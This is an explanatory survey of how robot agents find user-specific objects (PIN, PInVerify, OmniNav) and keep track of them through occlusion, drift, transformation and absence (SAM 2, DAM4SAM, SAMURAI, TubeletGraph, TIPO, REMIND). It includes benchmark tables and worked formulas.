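Beds and couches stay where they are, and the photographs in this task show them in their usual surroundings. *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder task, called PIN, for things that people carry around. It adds 338 computer models of objects to the scanned interiors, in 18 categories that include mugs, keys, wallets, backpacks and teddy bears. The target sits on a piece of furniture, such as a bed, table or sofa, on the storey where the agent starts. Up to six other objects of the same category and up to 13 objects of other categories are on the same storey.

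The agent receives either three pictures of the target on a plain background, showing the front, the back and the view from above, or three written descriptions. Annotators wrote the descriptions after seeing two objects at a time, describing one so that a reader could tell it from the other. The test has 1,193 trials in 35 scenes, with target objects that don't appear in the training trials. As before, the agent must stop within one metre of the target.

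Barsellotti and colleagues adapted existing methods to the task. Most explore as Mod-IIN does and differ in how they recognise the target. The DINOv2 version makes one embedding from each of the three pictures and compares each one with every patch of the camera image. If any patch scores above the threshold, the agent goes there.

The table also includes ZSON, a single network trained to turn images into movements, and OWL, a detector that looks for whatever matches the written description.

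| Method | Success with same-category distractors, % | Success without them, % | Stopped at a same-category distractor, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 14.84 | 23.13 | 26.15 |
| CLIP | 9.64 | 11.15 | 13.33 |
| ZSON | 9.14 | 10.39 | 21.12 |
| OWL | 7.29 | 8.22 | 12.66 |
| IEVE, adapted | 3.52 | not tested | 12.25 |
| SuperGlue, as in Mod-IIN | 3.27 | not tested | 7.38 |

DINOv2 did best, but it led the agent to a wrong object of the right kind far more often than to the right one. When it reported a match, the camera image contained the target 55 per cent of the time and only a same-category distractor 42 per cent of the time. It mostly confused objects of the same kind, such as two mugs, and rarely mistook a table lamp for a mug.

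Yet confusion between similar objects explains only part of the low score. When the same-category distractors were removed, nearly every reported match was correct, but the agent reported a match in only 39 per cent of trials. In the other trials, it either never came close enough to the target or saw it but scored it below the threshold.

These baselines date from 2024 and are built from methods designed for other tasks, so newer systems may do considerably better. Most also accept or reject an object from wherever they first see it, skipping the step that helped IEVE.

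### Why keypoint matching failed on plain backgrounds

SuperGlue succeeded in over half of trials as part of Mod-IIN but in only about 3 per cent in PIN. Barsellotti and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference pictures. In the earlier task, a photograph of a bed includes the headboard wall, lamp and window, which also supply keypoints, whereas a PIN picture of a mug shows only the mug.

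In one of Mod-IIN's successful searches, the target was a dining chair in a room with several identical chairs, and the agent stopped at the right one. The chair's own keypoints could not have distinguished it from the others. The match used the whole image, including the surroundings, so the agent in effect recognised where the photographer had stood.

That evidence disappears when the background is plain, and a small object seen from across a room has few keypoints of its own. A sum of weak, accidental matches can then pass the threshold as easily as a true match. In PIN, 80 per cent of the images that SuperGlue accepted contained neither the target nor any other object of its category. The adapted IEVE, which ignores images without an object of the right category, cut this to 52 per cent but succeeded hardly more often. The size of the objects must also matter, because a set of keys fills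 much less of the image than a couch does, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of the background.

If someone has moved a mug since its owner photographed it on its usual shelf, a keypoint matcher may lead the robot to the empty shelf or to another mug that has taken its place.

### How false matches add up

As with checking many pictures for a named object, the risk of a false match grows with each distractor the agent passes. If it wrongly accepts any one distractor with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *n* distractors is

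1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the agent wrongly accepts each distractor 5 per cent of the time (*f* = 5 per cent), its chance of accepting at least one of the six in a full PIN trial is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, it could wrongly accept each distractor only 0.9 per cent of the time.

A false match is slightly less likely in a real search, because the agent may reach the target before it has met all six distractors. If it meets the seven objects in random order, the chance of a false match before it reaches the target is about 14 per cent. But if it fails to recognise the target, it goes on to the remaining distractors. The errors are also unlikely to be independent in practice.

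### Checking a candidate from several sides

*PInVerify* (Jiang, 2026) tests only the decision that comes after the search. An agent stands near one object from the PIN collection and must decide whether it matches written descriptions of a target. The 3,000 test cases are divided equally among true matches, mismatches within the same category and mismatches between categories. The agent can look at the object from up to six directions, at distances between 0.9 and 1.7 metres. Some directions are unreachable, and from others something blocks the view.

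Jiang built two kinds of agent around a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The first needs no training. It breaks the description into up to eight attributes, such as "white" or "floral pattern", and asks the model about each one in every view. It gives little weight to views that barely show the object, so it doesn't treat a hidden pattern as missing. For the second agent, Jiang trained the same model on about 22,000 examples to give its answer and choose its next viewpoint directly.

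| Agent | All cases, % | True matches accepted, % | Same-category mismatches rejected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted directly as an agent | 70.6 | 14.6 | 97.3 |
| Attributes, one view | 84.4 | 65.2 | 91.8 |
| Attributes, several views | 85.0 | 59.6 | 96.5 |
| Trained agent | 85.6 | 74.5 | 83.9 |

Two thirds of the cases are mismatches, so an agent that always answered "no" would score 66.7 per cent overall. The untrained model in the first row is not much better. The models in the last two rows have almost the same overall score but make opposite kinds of mistake.

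The next table uses the formula for repeated errors to estimate how these error rates would affect a search. Its values are calculated, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that an agent meets the target and six distractors of the same category once each in random order, makes independent errors at the rates above, and stops at the first object it accepts.

| Agent | Right object, % | Wrong object, % | Nothing accepted, % |
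|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, several views | 53.7 | 13.7 | 32.6 |
| Trained agent | 46.8 | 44.3 | 8.9 |

The trained agent would bring back the wrong object more than three times as often. With only one distractor, it would be the better choice, finding the right object 69 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the other. A designer choosing between them therefore has to consider not only overall accuracy but also how many similar objects the home contains and whether the owner would rather receive the wrong mug or no mug.

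Viewing the object from more sides didn't clearly improve accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points, less than the test's margin of error of 1.3. With several views, the attribute method rejected more same-category mismatches but also more true matches, because each new view was another chance for some attribute to seem wrong. How the agent chose its next view made almost no difference. Accuracy was 84.9 per cent with random views, 84.8 with views spread as widely as possible, and 85.0 when the model chose.

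This seems to conflict with IEVE, which gained six to eight points by approaching, but the two agents start at different distances. IEVE's agent often starts many metres away, where the object may be too small in the image to match, so approaching supplies missing detail. Jiang's agent starts within 1.7 metres and already has most of that detail, so it can gain only what the object's other sides show. IEVE also measures the success of a whole search from a photograph, while Jiang's study measures a single decision from a description.

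Other sides of the object may still be informative despite Jiang's result. The tests used models with at most eight billion parameters, and Jiang suspects that their errors in reading a single view outweighed any benefit from choosing a better one. The trained agent also had trouble locating the object within the image. Its accuracy rose from 85.6 to 88.9 per cent when it was given the object's true bounding box. With the attribute method, accuracy was around 70 per cent for wallets, watches and keys, but above 92 per cent for backpacks and teddy bears.

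### Objects described by attributes and relations

A description can also mention what is around the object, which PIN's plain pictures don't show. *OmniNav* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles requests such as "the white plastic chair next to a table". A language model converts the request into a small graph before the search begins. One node represents the chair, with its colour and material, another represents the table, and a link between them records that they are near each other. The system can check four kinds of attribute (colour, material, shape and size) and four relations (on, near, above and below).

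When the robot sees a chair, it compares this graph with two sources: the map of objects that it has built up so far, and a vision-language model's account of the current image. Each source gets a score for how well the chair fits the request, and OmniNav combines them:

score = *w* × map score + (1 − *w*) × image score, where *w* = 1 − e^(−*N*/*N*₀)

*N* is the number of times the robot has observed the chair, and *N*₀ sets how quickly the map gains weight. If *N*₀ were 5, the map would count for 18 per cent of the score after one observation and 86 per cent after ten. An attribute that can't be judged from a source gets a neutral score, as a hidden pattern does in Jiang's method.

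If the combined score is high enough, the robot accepts the chair at once. Otherwise it remembers the chair as a possibility and may come back to it. To decide when, it takes the best score so far and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the robot explores more of the space:

adjusted score = best score − *β* × (1 − share explored)

With *β* = 0.5, a best score of 0.7 becomes 0.3 when the robot has explored a fifth of the space and 0.65 when it has explored nine tenths. The robot therefore doesn't accept a doubtful candidate until it has had a chance to find a better one. This makes part of the problem one of identification again.

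OmniNav also decides where to look next. It estimates how likely each part of the building is to contain the target from the objects already seen there, since a mug is more likely near a sink than near a bathtub. If the robot then searches a share *s* of that area without finding the target, it reduces the original probability *p*:

new probability = (1 − *s*)*p* / ((1 − *s*)*p* + 1 − *p*)

If there is initially a 60 per cent chance that the object is in an area, that chance falls to 43 per cent when the robot has searched half the area without finding the object, and to 13 per cent when it has searched nine tenths.

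The formula assumes that the robot always recognises the target in any part it searches. If it recognised the target only 60 per cent of the time, the correct figure after searching nine tenths would be 41 per cent, not 13. A robot that overlooks the mug in the kitchen will therefore give up on the kitchen too soon. Missed targets were the most common cause of failure in Mod-IIN, so this error could matter in practice.

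Tang and colleagues report the highest success rates among the methods they compared, both in searches for a category of object and in searches for a described object. Spatial relations help most when similar objects are in different places, such as one white chair by the table and another by the window. If two matching white chairs are at the same table, both fit the request.

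## How does tracking keep hold of an object while it moves or changes?

Once a robot has found the right mug, a tracker can outline the mug in each later frame by matching it to how it looked a fraction of a second earlier, so the robot doesn't have to identify it from scratch each time. The outline also gives the robot's arm a target. The mug looks different when it turns or moves into shadow, so the tracker has to update its memory, and each update could store the wrong object.

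### How SAM 2 follows an object

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes the tracker that many later trackers build on. To start it, a user marks the object in one frame with a click, a box or an outline. SAM 2 turns this into a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. A small network called the memory encoder combines the mask with the frame's features (the numbers that describe each region of the picture) and stores the result.

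When the next frame arrives, the image encoder computes its features without any reference to the target. A step called memory attention then compares each region of the new frame with the regions in memory and collects information from those it matches best. In its standard form, attention computes

collected information = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ₘ)

Here *s*ⱼ is the match score between the new region and stored region *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the information stored about region *j*, including whether it lay inside the mask. If a new region scores 3 against a stored piece of the mug and 1 against a stored piece of the table, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new region receives mostly information from the mug.

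As in SAM, a decoder turns the result into three possible masks and predicts how well each one overlaps the object's true outline. SAM 2 outputs the mask with the highest predicted overlap. A separate output estimates whether the object is visible at all.

Finally, the memory encoder stores the new frame with its predicted mask. The memory always keeps the first frame, the only one the user marked, along with the six most recent frames. At 30 frames per second, those six cover a fifth of a second. SAM 2 stores whole frames, including whatever surrounded the mug, so a second mug outside the mask becomes an example of background.

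If SAM 2 loses the object, a single click in a later frame can restore the track, but a robot working alone has no one to provide that click.

### The trade-off between updating and drift

An invented example shows why recent frames help. Suppose each embedding is an arrow on a flat dial, so that cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. As someone turns the owner's mug, its arrow rotates 10 degrees clockwise per frame. The arrow for a nearby lookalike stays 30 degrees anticlockwise of where the mug's arrow began. One tracker stores only the first frame, and another stores only the previous frame.

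| Moment | Memory | Similarity to the mug | Similarity to the lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 4, both visible | first frame | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Frame 4, both visible | previous frame | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Frame 5, a hand hides the mug | previous frame | not visible | 0.34 |
| Frame 6, the mug is back | previous frame, now the lookalike | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By frame 4, the mug has turned so far from its first appearance that the lookalike matches the fixed memory better than the mug does. The mug still matches the updating memory best, because the view stored there is only 10 degrees from the current one. But when a hand hides the mug in frame 5, the lookalike is the best match left. If the tracker accepts it, the tracker has made an identity switch, and the lookalike enters the memory. The lookalike then remains the better match even if the mug turns back to its original side, where it would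 again match the fixed memory perfectly. Engineers call this corruption of the memory "drift", whether it happens gradually or suddenly.

A threshold of 0.6 would prevent the switch in frame 5, because the tracker would mark the mug as absent. The same threshold would also make the tracker lose the mug if someone turned it 60 degrees between two frames.

As a compromise, SAM 2 keeps both the first frame and recent ones in memory, but it still drifts. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) shows SAM 2 following one zebra in a herd, then switching to the wrong one after another zebra partly hides the target. In another video, it follows a bus until the bus is completely hidden, and doesn't find it again. SAM 2 updates its memory even when the target is absent, so within six frames of the bus disappearing, the recent frames in memory no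 longer show it.

### A separate memory for lookalikes

The same team had already proposed a remedy in *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (Videnovic, Lukezic and Kristan, 2024). Their tracker, now called DAM4SAM, reorganises SAM 2's memory without retraining the network.

One half, the recent appearance memory, has three slots for following changes in the target. It always includes the latest frame but otherwise adds only every fifth one, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It stores nothing when the predicted mask is empty.

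The other half, the distractor-resolving memory, holds the first frame and up to three later frames in which the tracker outlined the target correctly while a lookalike was in view. Such a frame shows the owner's mug marked as the target and the neighbour's as background. SAM 2 labels its recent frames by age, but DAM4SAM does not label these frames by age, so an old example can count as much as a new one.

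To find these frames, DAM4SAM uses the masks that SAM 2 rejects. Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before SAM 2 switches to a lookalike, its chosen mask is still correct, but one of the alternatives already covers the lookalike. DAM4SAM measures this disagreement by drawing one box around the chosen mask and another around the chosen mask together with the largest connected piece of an alternative:

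ratio = area of the first box / area of the second box

Suppose the mug's mask fits in a box of 100 by 120 pixels, and an alternative mask extends to the next mug, which widens the box to 250 pixels. The ratio of the box areas is 12,000 / 30,000 = 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.7, so the frame is a candidate for storage. If the alternative only added a bit of handle and widened the box to 115 pixels, the ratio would be 0.87 and the frame would not be a candidate.

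DAM4SAM also requires evidence that the chosen mask is right. SAM 2's predicted overlap must exceed 0.8, and the mask's area must be within 20 per cent of its median over the last ten frames. The researchers tested these rules by adding them separately. In the table, robustness is the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target, and quality combines robustness with the accuracy of the outline.

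| Memory rule | Quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, an improved release of SAM 2 | 0.649 | 0.887 |
| No storage when the mask is empty | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| The same, storing every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.914 |
| Second memory, updated whenever tracking is reliable | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Second memory, updated whenever masks disagree | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| Second memory, updated only when both hold (DAM4SAM) | 0.694 | 0.944 |

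Choosing which frames to store by mask disagreement alone gave lower tracking quality than the original SAM 2.1. Masks also disagree when the chosen one is wrong, and storing that frame makes the mistake permanent. The method therefore depends heavily on the reliability check, which uses SAM 2's own estimate of its accuracy. A tracker that had already switched to the wrong mug would pass the check if that estimate was high.

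### What the gains on DiDi measure

These scores come from DiDi (short for "distractor-distilled"), a dataset the team built because most standard test videos had become too easy for modern trackers. They started with 808 videos from existing benchmarks and used DINOv2 to find image regions that resemble the target. A frame qualified if the similar area outside the target was more than half as large as the similar area inside it. They kept the 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames qualified. These videos average about 1,500 frames each.

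DAM4SAM lost the target in 5.6 per cent of frames, about half of SAM 2.1's 11.3 per cent. The gain held for all four network sizes, and the largest version slowed only from 13.2 to 11.8 frames per second. The better training that turned SAM 2 into SAM 2.1 had raised quality from 0.627 to 0.649, and DAM4SAM's new memory added about twice as much.

DiDi's selection rule picks out anything that looks similar to the target, including scenery, so its lookalikes aren't all objects of the same category. In one of DAM4SAM's failures, the tracker loses a white rabbit against an avalanche. In another kind of failure, the tracked region grows from part of an object to the whole. Neither failure confuses two objects of the same kind, such as two mugs, so the robustness score doesn't measure how often a tracker switches between such objects. The videos last about 50 seconds at 30 frames per second, which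 is too short to test whether a tracker can recover an object after minutes out of view.

LaSOT, a set of 280 test videos sorted by difficulty, provides better evidence of how tracking handles changes in a target's appearance. The scores measure how well the tracker's boxes overlap the true ones, with 100 as perfect.

| Videos with | SAM 2.1 | DAM4SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition | 70.0 | 75.1 |
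| Change of viewpoint | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Change of lighting | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| Full occlusion | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| Change of shape | 71.7 | 76.1 |

DAM4SAM scores slightly below its average on videos where the viewpoint changes, and matches its average on videos where the lighting changes. As a mug turns, its back comes into view gradually, so each view is similar to the last. Full occlusion is the hardest of these conditions because it interrupts that sequence of similar views.

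### Using motion to choose what to remember

When two identical balls roll past each other, a tracker can tell them apart by their direction but not by their appearance. SAMURAI, another extension of SAM 2, uses motion this way, with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and speed from noisy measurements and predicting where it will be next. As Aktas, Markham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX*, SAMURAI scores how well a mask fits the predicted motion and stores only frames with a good motion score and a good mask.

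This helps if the balls keep rolling as they pass. If they collide, or a hand grabs one while the other hides it, the prediction may point to the wrong ball. On DiDi, SAMURAI reached a quality score of 0.680, about two thirds of the way from SAM 2.1's score to DAM4SAM's.

Aktas and colleagues compared the trackers on 46 videos of fast-moving objects, such as a falling key and a thrown tennis ball. Speed weakens the main advantage of video because the object may be blurred and may not overlap its position in the previous frame. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes was 0.505 for DAM4SAM, 0.488 for SAMURAI, 0.461 for SAM 2 and 0.438 for EfficientTAM, a lighter version of SAM 2.

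The trackers ranked differently across the four collections in the test. SAMURAI came first on one with very small objects that rarely overlap their previous positions, where a motion model should help most. DAM4SAM led on two others and SAM 2 on the fourth. SAMURAI ran with a smaller image encoder than SAM 2 and DAM4SAM, so the comparison may understate the value of its motion rule. The test has so few videos that gaps of two or three hundredths are weak evidence for ranking the methods. Every tracker failed almost completely on at least one video.

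The test barely measures whether a tracker stays on the same object. Aktas and colleagues left out a video of several balls because its labels don't record which ball is which. They also ignored frames in which the target is out of view, so a tracker wasn't penalized for following another object during those frames.

### When the object itself changes

Turning a mug changes its appearance but leaves it whole, while slicing an apple exposes white flesh that no earlier frame showed and splits one connected region into several. The VOST dataset, which Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon introduced in 2023, tests trackers on changes like slicing in first-person video. Its 70 validation videos, each about 22 seconds long, show people breaking, tearing and reshaping things.

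*Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares trackers, including the team's own TubeletGraph, on VOST and on DAVIS, whose objects do not transform. Scores are the percentage overlap between the predicted and true masks.

| Tracker | DAVIS | VOST | VOST, last quarter of each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 85.7 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| DAM4SAM | 86.2 | 48.8 | 33.6 |
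| SAMURAI | 85.6 | 49.8 | 34.0 |
| TubeletGraph | 85.6 | 51.0 | 36.9 |

Blur and fast camera movement also make VOST harder, so the transformations don't explain the whole gap. But the low scores near the end, when most of the change has happened, suggest that the transformations matter a great deal. DAM4SAM's extra memory hardly helps here. Videnović and colleagues measured a larger gain on VOST, from 53.1 to 55.4, but their score also includes the accuracy of the outline's edge, and they stored frames more often to suit the dataset's low frame rate.

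SAM 2.1's errors on VOST are mostly omissions. Over 70 per cent of the pixels it marked belonged to the target, but it found only 54.5 per cent of the target's pixels. For instance, a tracker may drop the white pieces after someone slices a red apple. Training SAM 2.1 on other VOST videos raised the share of target pixels it found to 65.6 per cent, but this requires people to outline many examples of each kind of change.

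TubeletGraph looks for the missing pieces without such training. It divides the first frame into regions and uses SAM 2.1 to track all of them, including the table and the hands. Each track is called a tubelet. When a later frame contains a region that no existing track covers, TubeletGraph starts a new track there. Existing objects already have tracks, so a missing slice should be among the new ones.

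A new tubelet joins the target only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether it began near the target:

proximity = the largest share of the new region that any of SAM 2.1's three masks for the target covers

If a slice covers 1,000 pixels and an alternative mask for the apple includes 400 of them, the proximity is 0.4, above the required 0.3. The second test requires a CLIP similarity above 0.7 between the new piece and the earlier target. This test can exclude a hand that appears beside the apple. A language model then describes what happened.

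The CLIP test mainly checks whether something is the right kind of object, so a slice of a different apple that rolls into view could pass it. If the slice first appears right next to the target, it could pass the proximity test too. Mistakes in the underlying tracker also carry over into TubeletGraph's results. In one failure, a track switched from a stream of batter to an omelette, and TubeletGraph kept the omelette as part of the target.

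When an alternative mask reaches beyond the chosen one, DAM4SAM and TubeletGraph use the extra area in opposite ways. DAM4SAM may store it as background, while TubeletGraph treats it as a sign that a new piece there belongs to the target. Each interpretation is right in the situation it was designed for. A system that combined the two would need some way to distinguish an apple that has just split from an apple with another beside it.

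TubeletGraph also takes about seven seconds per frame, because it tracks the whole scene. *Efficient Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2026) introduces FluxGraph, which searches only where SAM 2's masks disagree. FluxGraph ran about three to five times faster than TubeletGraph and scored 52.8 on VOST, 3.0 points above SAMURAI.

Sun and colleagues tested tracking of liquids and melting objects on M³-VOS, a set of 479 videos of objects that change between solid, liquid and gas. SAM 2.1 scored 71.3, TubeletGraph 74.2 and ReVOS 75.6. ReVOS combines memory running forward and backward through the video. It assumes that objects become more disordered as they change, so the later, messier frames are easier to interpret when the video is run backward. A robot acting in real time can't run a backward pass from frames that haven't happened yet. None of these averages separates folding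 from cutting or tearing, so they don't show whether a folded towel is easier to follow than a sliced apple.

### Telling a split from a hidden middle

A mask can break in two because the object came apart or because a finger covers its middle. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with a system called TIPO. When the mask of a pen breaks into two pieces, TIPO picks a point on each piece and prompts SAM's decoder to outline the object at that point. If a finger hides the middle, both outlines should cover the whole pen. If someone has removed the cap, one outline should cover the cap and the other the body.

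TIPO then scores each possible grouping of the pieces by multiplying, over its groups,

inner × (1 − outer)

For a group of pieces, "inner" is the average share of the group that each of its outlines covers, and "outer" is the share of the pieces outside the group that the group's outlines cover. When the finger is in the way, treating the pen as one object scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Treating it as two objects scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 for each piece, and so 0 overall. When the cap is off, treating the pen as two objects scores 1. Treating it as one scores 0.5, because each outline covers only its own piece and the two shares average to a half.

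TIPO uses a similar score to detect objects that someone has joined together. A vision-language model then checks the best proposal against earlier frames before TIPO accepts it.

The team tested TIPO on VISTA, a set of 50 videos in which people take things apart 132 times and put things together 124 times. A detected change counts only if its timing and the objects before and after it are all correct. On a score out of 100 that reflects both missed changes and false alarms, TIPO reached 44.7 and TubeletGraph 12.5. TubeletGraph can't represent joining, but it also scored lower than TIPO on videos that contained only separations, 25.6 to 39.8.

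With SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, TubeletGraph's score on the full set fell to 3.3, while TIPO scored 42.5. TubeletGraph searches for new pieces only after the tracker has lost part of the object, which happens less often with SAM 3. TIPO instead checks every frame for a change.

By the last frame of each video, 87.1 per cent of the objects that TIPO with SAM 2.1 reported matched real ones, but it had found only 58.7 per cent of the real objects. Gardenal and colleagues suspect that it misses small parts. It processed 1.8 frames per second, which is slow for a moving arm.

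TIPO did much worse on the VOST videos. Sun and colleagues had labelled 108 changes in them, and a change counts as found if the system notices it at the right time and outlines every resulting piece. With SAM 2.1, TIPO found 2.2 per cent of the changes and TubeletGraph found 13.0 per cent. Gardenal and colleagues object that this measure does not penalise false alarms, and show that a crude program reporting 900 changes scores 13.9. The objection is fair, but TIPO still missed nearly every change. VISTA consists mostly of furniture and other things made of rigid parts, so TIPO's success there may not extend to food or cloth.

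### Which piece is still the target?

To score a tracker after an object splits, researchers have to decide what counts as the target. In the task that Sun and colleagues define, every piece of the original object remains part of the target. A tracker that perfectly follows only one half of a cut apple therefore gets an overlap of about 50 per cent. Under the same rule, a sheet of foil is part of the target after someone pulls it out of its box.

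When an object splits or several objects join, VISTA ends the old identities and starts new ones, even for a piece that looks almost unchanged. A graph records which objects turned into which. If someone unscrews a moka pot (a stovetop coffee maker), the pot's identity ends and its parts get new ones. When they screw it together again, the result is a new object in the graph.

A robot's designer needs a further rule for requests such as "bring my cup" after the handle has broken off. In a graph like VISTA's, the old cup has no single successor, and if all the pieces count, both the body and the handle fit the request. The owner probably wants the piece that still holds coffee. Giving the name to the largest piece would work here, but not for an apple cut in half. The right successor also depends on what the owner asked for. If somebody pours the coffee into a flask, the robot should bring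 the cup for "my cup" but the flask for "my coffee".

A graph makes reassembly easier to handle. A program could restore the name "my moka pot" if every part of the rebuilt pot came from the original. If two people took apart identical pots at the same table and mixed up the filters, the graph would show the swap, provided the tracker had kept the filters distinct. The owner would still have to decide whether a pot with somebody else's filter is hers.

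## How can an agent recognise an object after losing sight of it?

A tracker relies on each frame looking much like the one before. It loses that continuity when a robot leaves the kitchen and can no longer see its owner's mug. If the robot comes back two minutes later, a camera running at 30 frames per second has recorded 3,600 frames without the mug. The robot may enter through another door and see the mug's other side under different light. The mug's earlier motion doesn't help the tracker find it either, because only the camera has moved.

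Many trackers also end an object's track when it leaves the picture. When the robot returns, they give the mug a new number, as if it were another mug. SAM 2's memory soon holds only the first frame and pictures of the corridor. DAM4SAM still has some of the last frames that showed the mug, but these may all show the same side.

### What REMIND stores about an object

*REMIND* describes a system for recognising objects after losing sight of them. It uses an ordinary colour camera and doesn't need depth measurements or the robot's position. A detector outlines every object in the frame and labels its category. A small frozen DINOv3 network then computes features for each image patch, and the system uses these features to derive three kinds of embedding for each object.

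The object embedding is the average of the patches inside the outline, with less weight given to those only partly inside. The part embeddings come from grouping similar patches within the object, usually into three to five groups. For a chair, these might be the seat, back and legs. The background embeddings describe two rings of patches around the object. For a mug on a worktop, the rings might contain the worktop and the tiles behind it.

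REMIND keeps a working memory and a stable memory for each kind of embedding. New views go into the working memory. If a new embedding is almost the same as a stored one, the program blends the two. Otherwise it stores the new one separately, so the front and back of a mug can have different embeddings. Once enough sightings support an embedding, REMIND promotes it to the stable memory, which changes more slowly. When an object goes out of view, the program marks it as inactive but keeps both memories until a time limit expires.

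To limit drift, REMIND updates these memories according to how clear the match was. A clear match can add new embeddings, an uncertain one only adjusts existing embeddings slightly, and a weak one changes nothing. A lookalike can still enter the memory if it matches well enough to count as clear.

### Combining appearance, background and neighbours

The program compares each new detection with every stored object of the same category. For the object embedding, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any stored view. It then combines the three kinds of evidence:

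score = Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the similarity for one kind of evidence and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The factor *q*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of poor evidence, such as an object embedding that comes from only a few patches.

Suppose a room has two identical chairs, one by the window and one by a bookcase. The robot returns and looks at the chair by the window, and every *q*ᵢ is 1.

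| Evidence | Weight | Similarity to the window chair's record | Similarity to the bookcase chair's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Parts | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Combined score | | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The chairs themselves provide no evidence about which is which, so the background decides the match.

REMIND also records which objects usually appear together and how they are arranged. It first finds detections that clearly match stored objects, such as a kettle and a toaster, and uses them as reference points. When it then compares a detected mug with the stored mugs, it gives a small bonus to one that usually stands beside them and a penalty to one from another room. If the nearby objects conflict strongly enough with a match, REMIND rules it out.

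### Assigning all the detections together

SAM 2 and DAM4SAM keep a separate memory for each object, and neither prevents two memories from being matched to the same object. REMIND instead assigns all detections of a category to stored identities in one step. The table below gives an invented example of why this can matter. The robot sees two chairs, one on the left and one on the right, and compares each with two stored identities.

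| Detection | Similarity to chair 1 | Similarity to chair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left chair | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Right chair | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If each detection takes its best match, both become chair 1, which is impossible because they are two different chairs. Joint assignment uses each identity only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total score. Calling the left chair 1 and the right chair 2 gives 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65. The reverse gives 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, so the program chooses the first pairing. REMIND finds the best pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that avoids trying every combination.

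A greedy rule, which accepts the best pair first, would reach the same answer here. It would fail if the left chair scored 0.90 against chair 1 and 0.85 against chair 2, while the right chair scored 0.80 and 0.30. The greedy rule would match the left chair to chair 1 and the right chair to chair 2, for a total of 1.20. Joint assignment would swap the two matches, for a total of 1.65.

The program must also allow for chairs it has never seen, so it adds a "new object" option with its own score. If that score is 0.65 and the right chair in the table matches chair 2 at only 0.40, treating the right chair as new gives the highest total.

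Joint assignment helps only when the competing objects are in view together. If the robot saw the right chair alone, the best match would be chair 1. In such cases, REMIND marks a match as ambiguous if the two best scores are close, as 0.80 and 0.75 are, and collects more frames before assigning an identity.

### Scoring identity over a whole sequence

Researchers often measure how well a system keeps identities correct with a score called IDF1. The scoring program first pairs each real object with at most one of the system's identity labels, choosing the pairs that produce the most agreement over the whole video. It then computes

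IDF1 = 2*C* / (*P* + *T*)

A sighting is one object in one frame. *C* is the number of sightings the system labelled correctly, *P* is the number of labels it assigned, and *T* is the number of real sightings. The score is the harmonic mean of *C*/*P*, the share of labels that are right, and *C*/*T*, the share of real sightings that have the right label.

Suppose a chair is in view for 60 frames, the robot leaves, and the chair is in view for 40 more frames after the robot returns. A system that calls it "chair 1" before the gap and "chair 7" afterwards gets an IDF1 of 2 × 60 / (100 + 100), or 60 per cent. A count of label changes would make the system look nearly perfect, because the label changed only once, but IDF1 penalises all 40 later frames with the wrong label.

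### How well REMIND kept identities

The team recorded a video of 2 minutes 17 seconds. The camera films one room, moves to a more cluttered one, passes through a much darker area and returns to the first room. The rooms contain several similar laptops, remote controls, forks and pairs of scissors. The second test used ScanNet++, a large public collection of scanned indoor scenes with labelled objects.

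These tests compared REMIND mainly with DAM4SAM and MASA. MASA, a tracker from 2024, learned to match objects of any kind from automatically outlined images, and it does not use an object's background or neighbours. To make the comparison fairer after long gaps, the team kept MASA's memory active for the whole video and switched off a filter that rejects matches far apart in the image.

The table gives IDF1 in per cent. In the columns marked "true outlines", REMIND and MASA received correct outlines of every object in every frame. DAM4SAM received each object's outline only once, when the object first appeared, because it is built to track an object from a single starting outline.

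| System | Own video, true outlines | Own video, detector | ScanNet++, true outlines | ScanNet++, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMIND | 90.35 | 75.45 | 62.47 | 48.07 |
| DAM4SAM | 70.53 | 64.54 | incomplete | incomplete |
| MASA | 53.84 | 45.76 | 54.89 | 50.56 |

REMIND correctly identified the object in about nine in ten sightings on its own video. Its 20-point lead over DAM4SAM overstates the difference in recognition, because DAM4SAM also loses points for objects it fails to outline. Of the labels DAM4SAM gave, 77.6 per cent were right. REMIND's lead shrinks to 11 points when an ordinary detector supplies the outlines.

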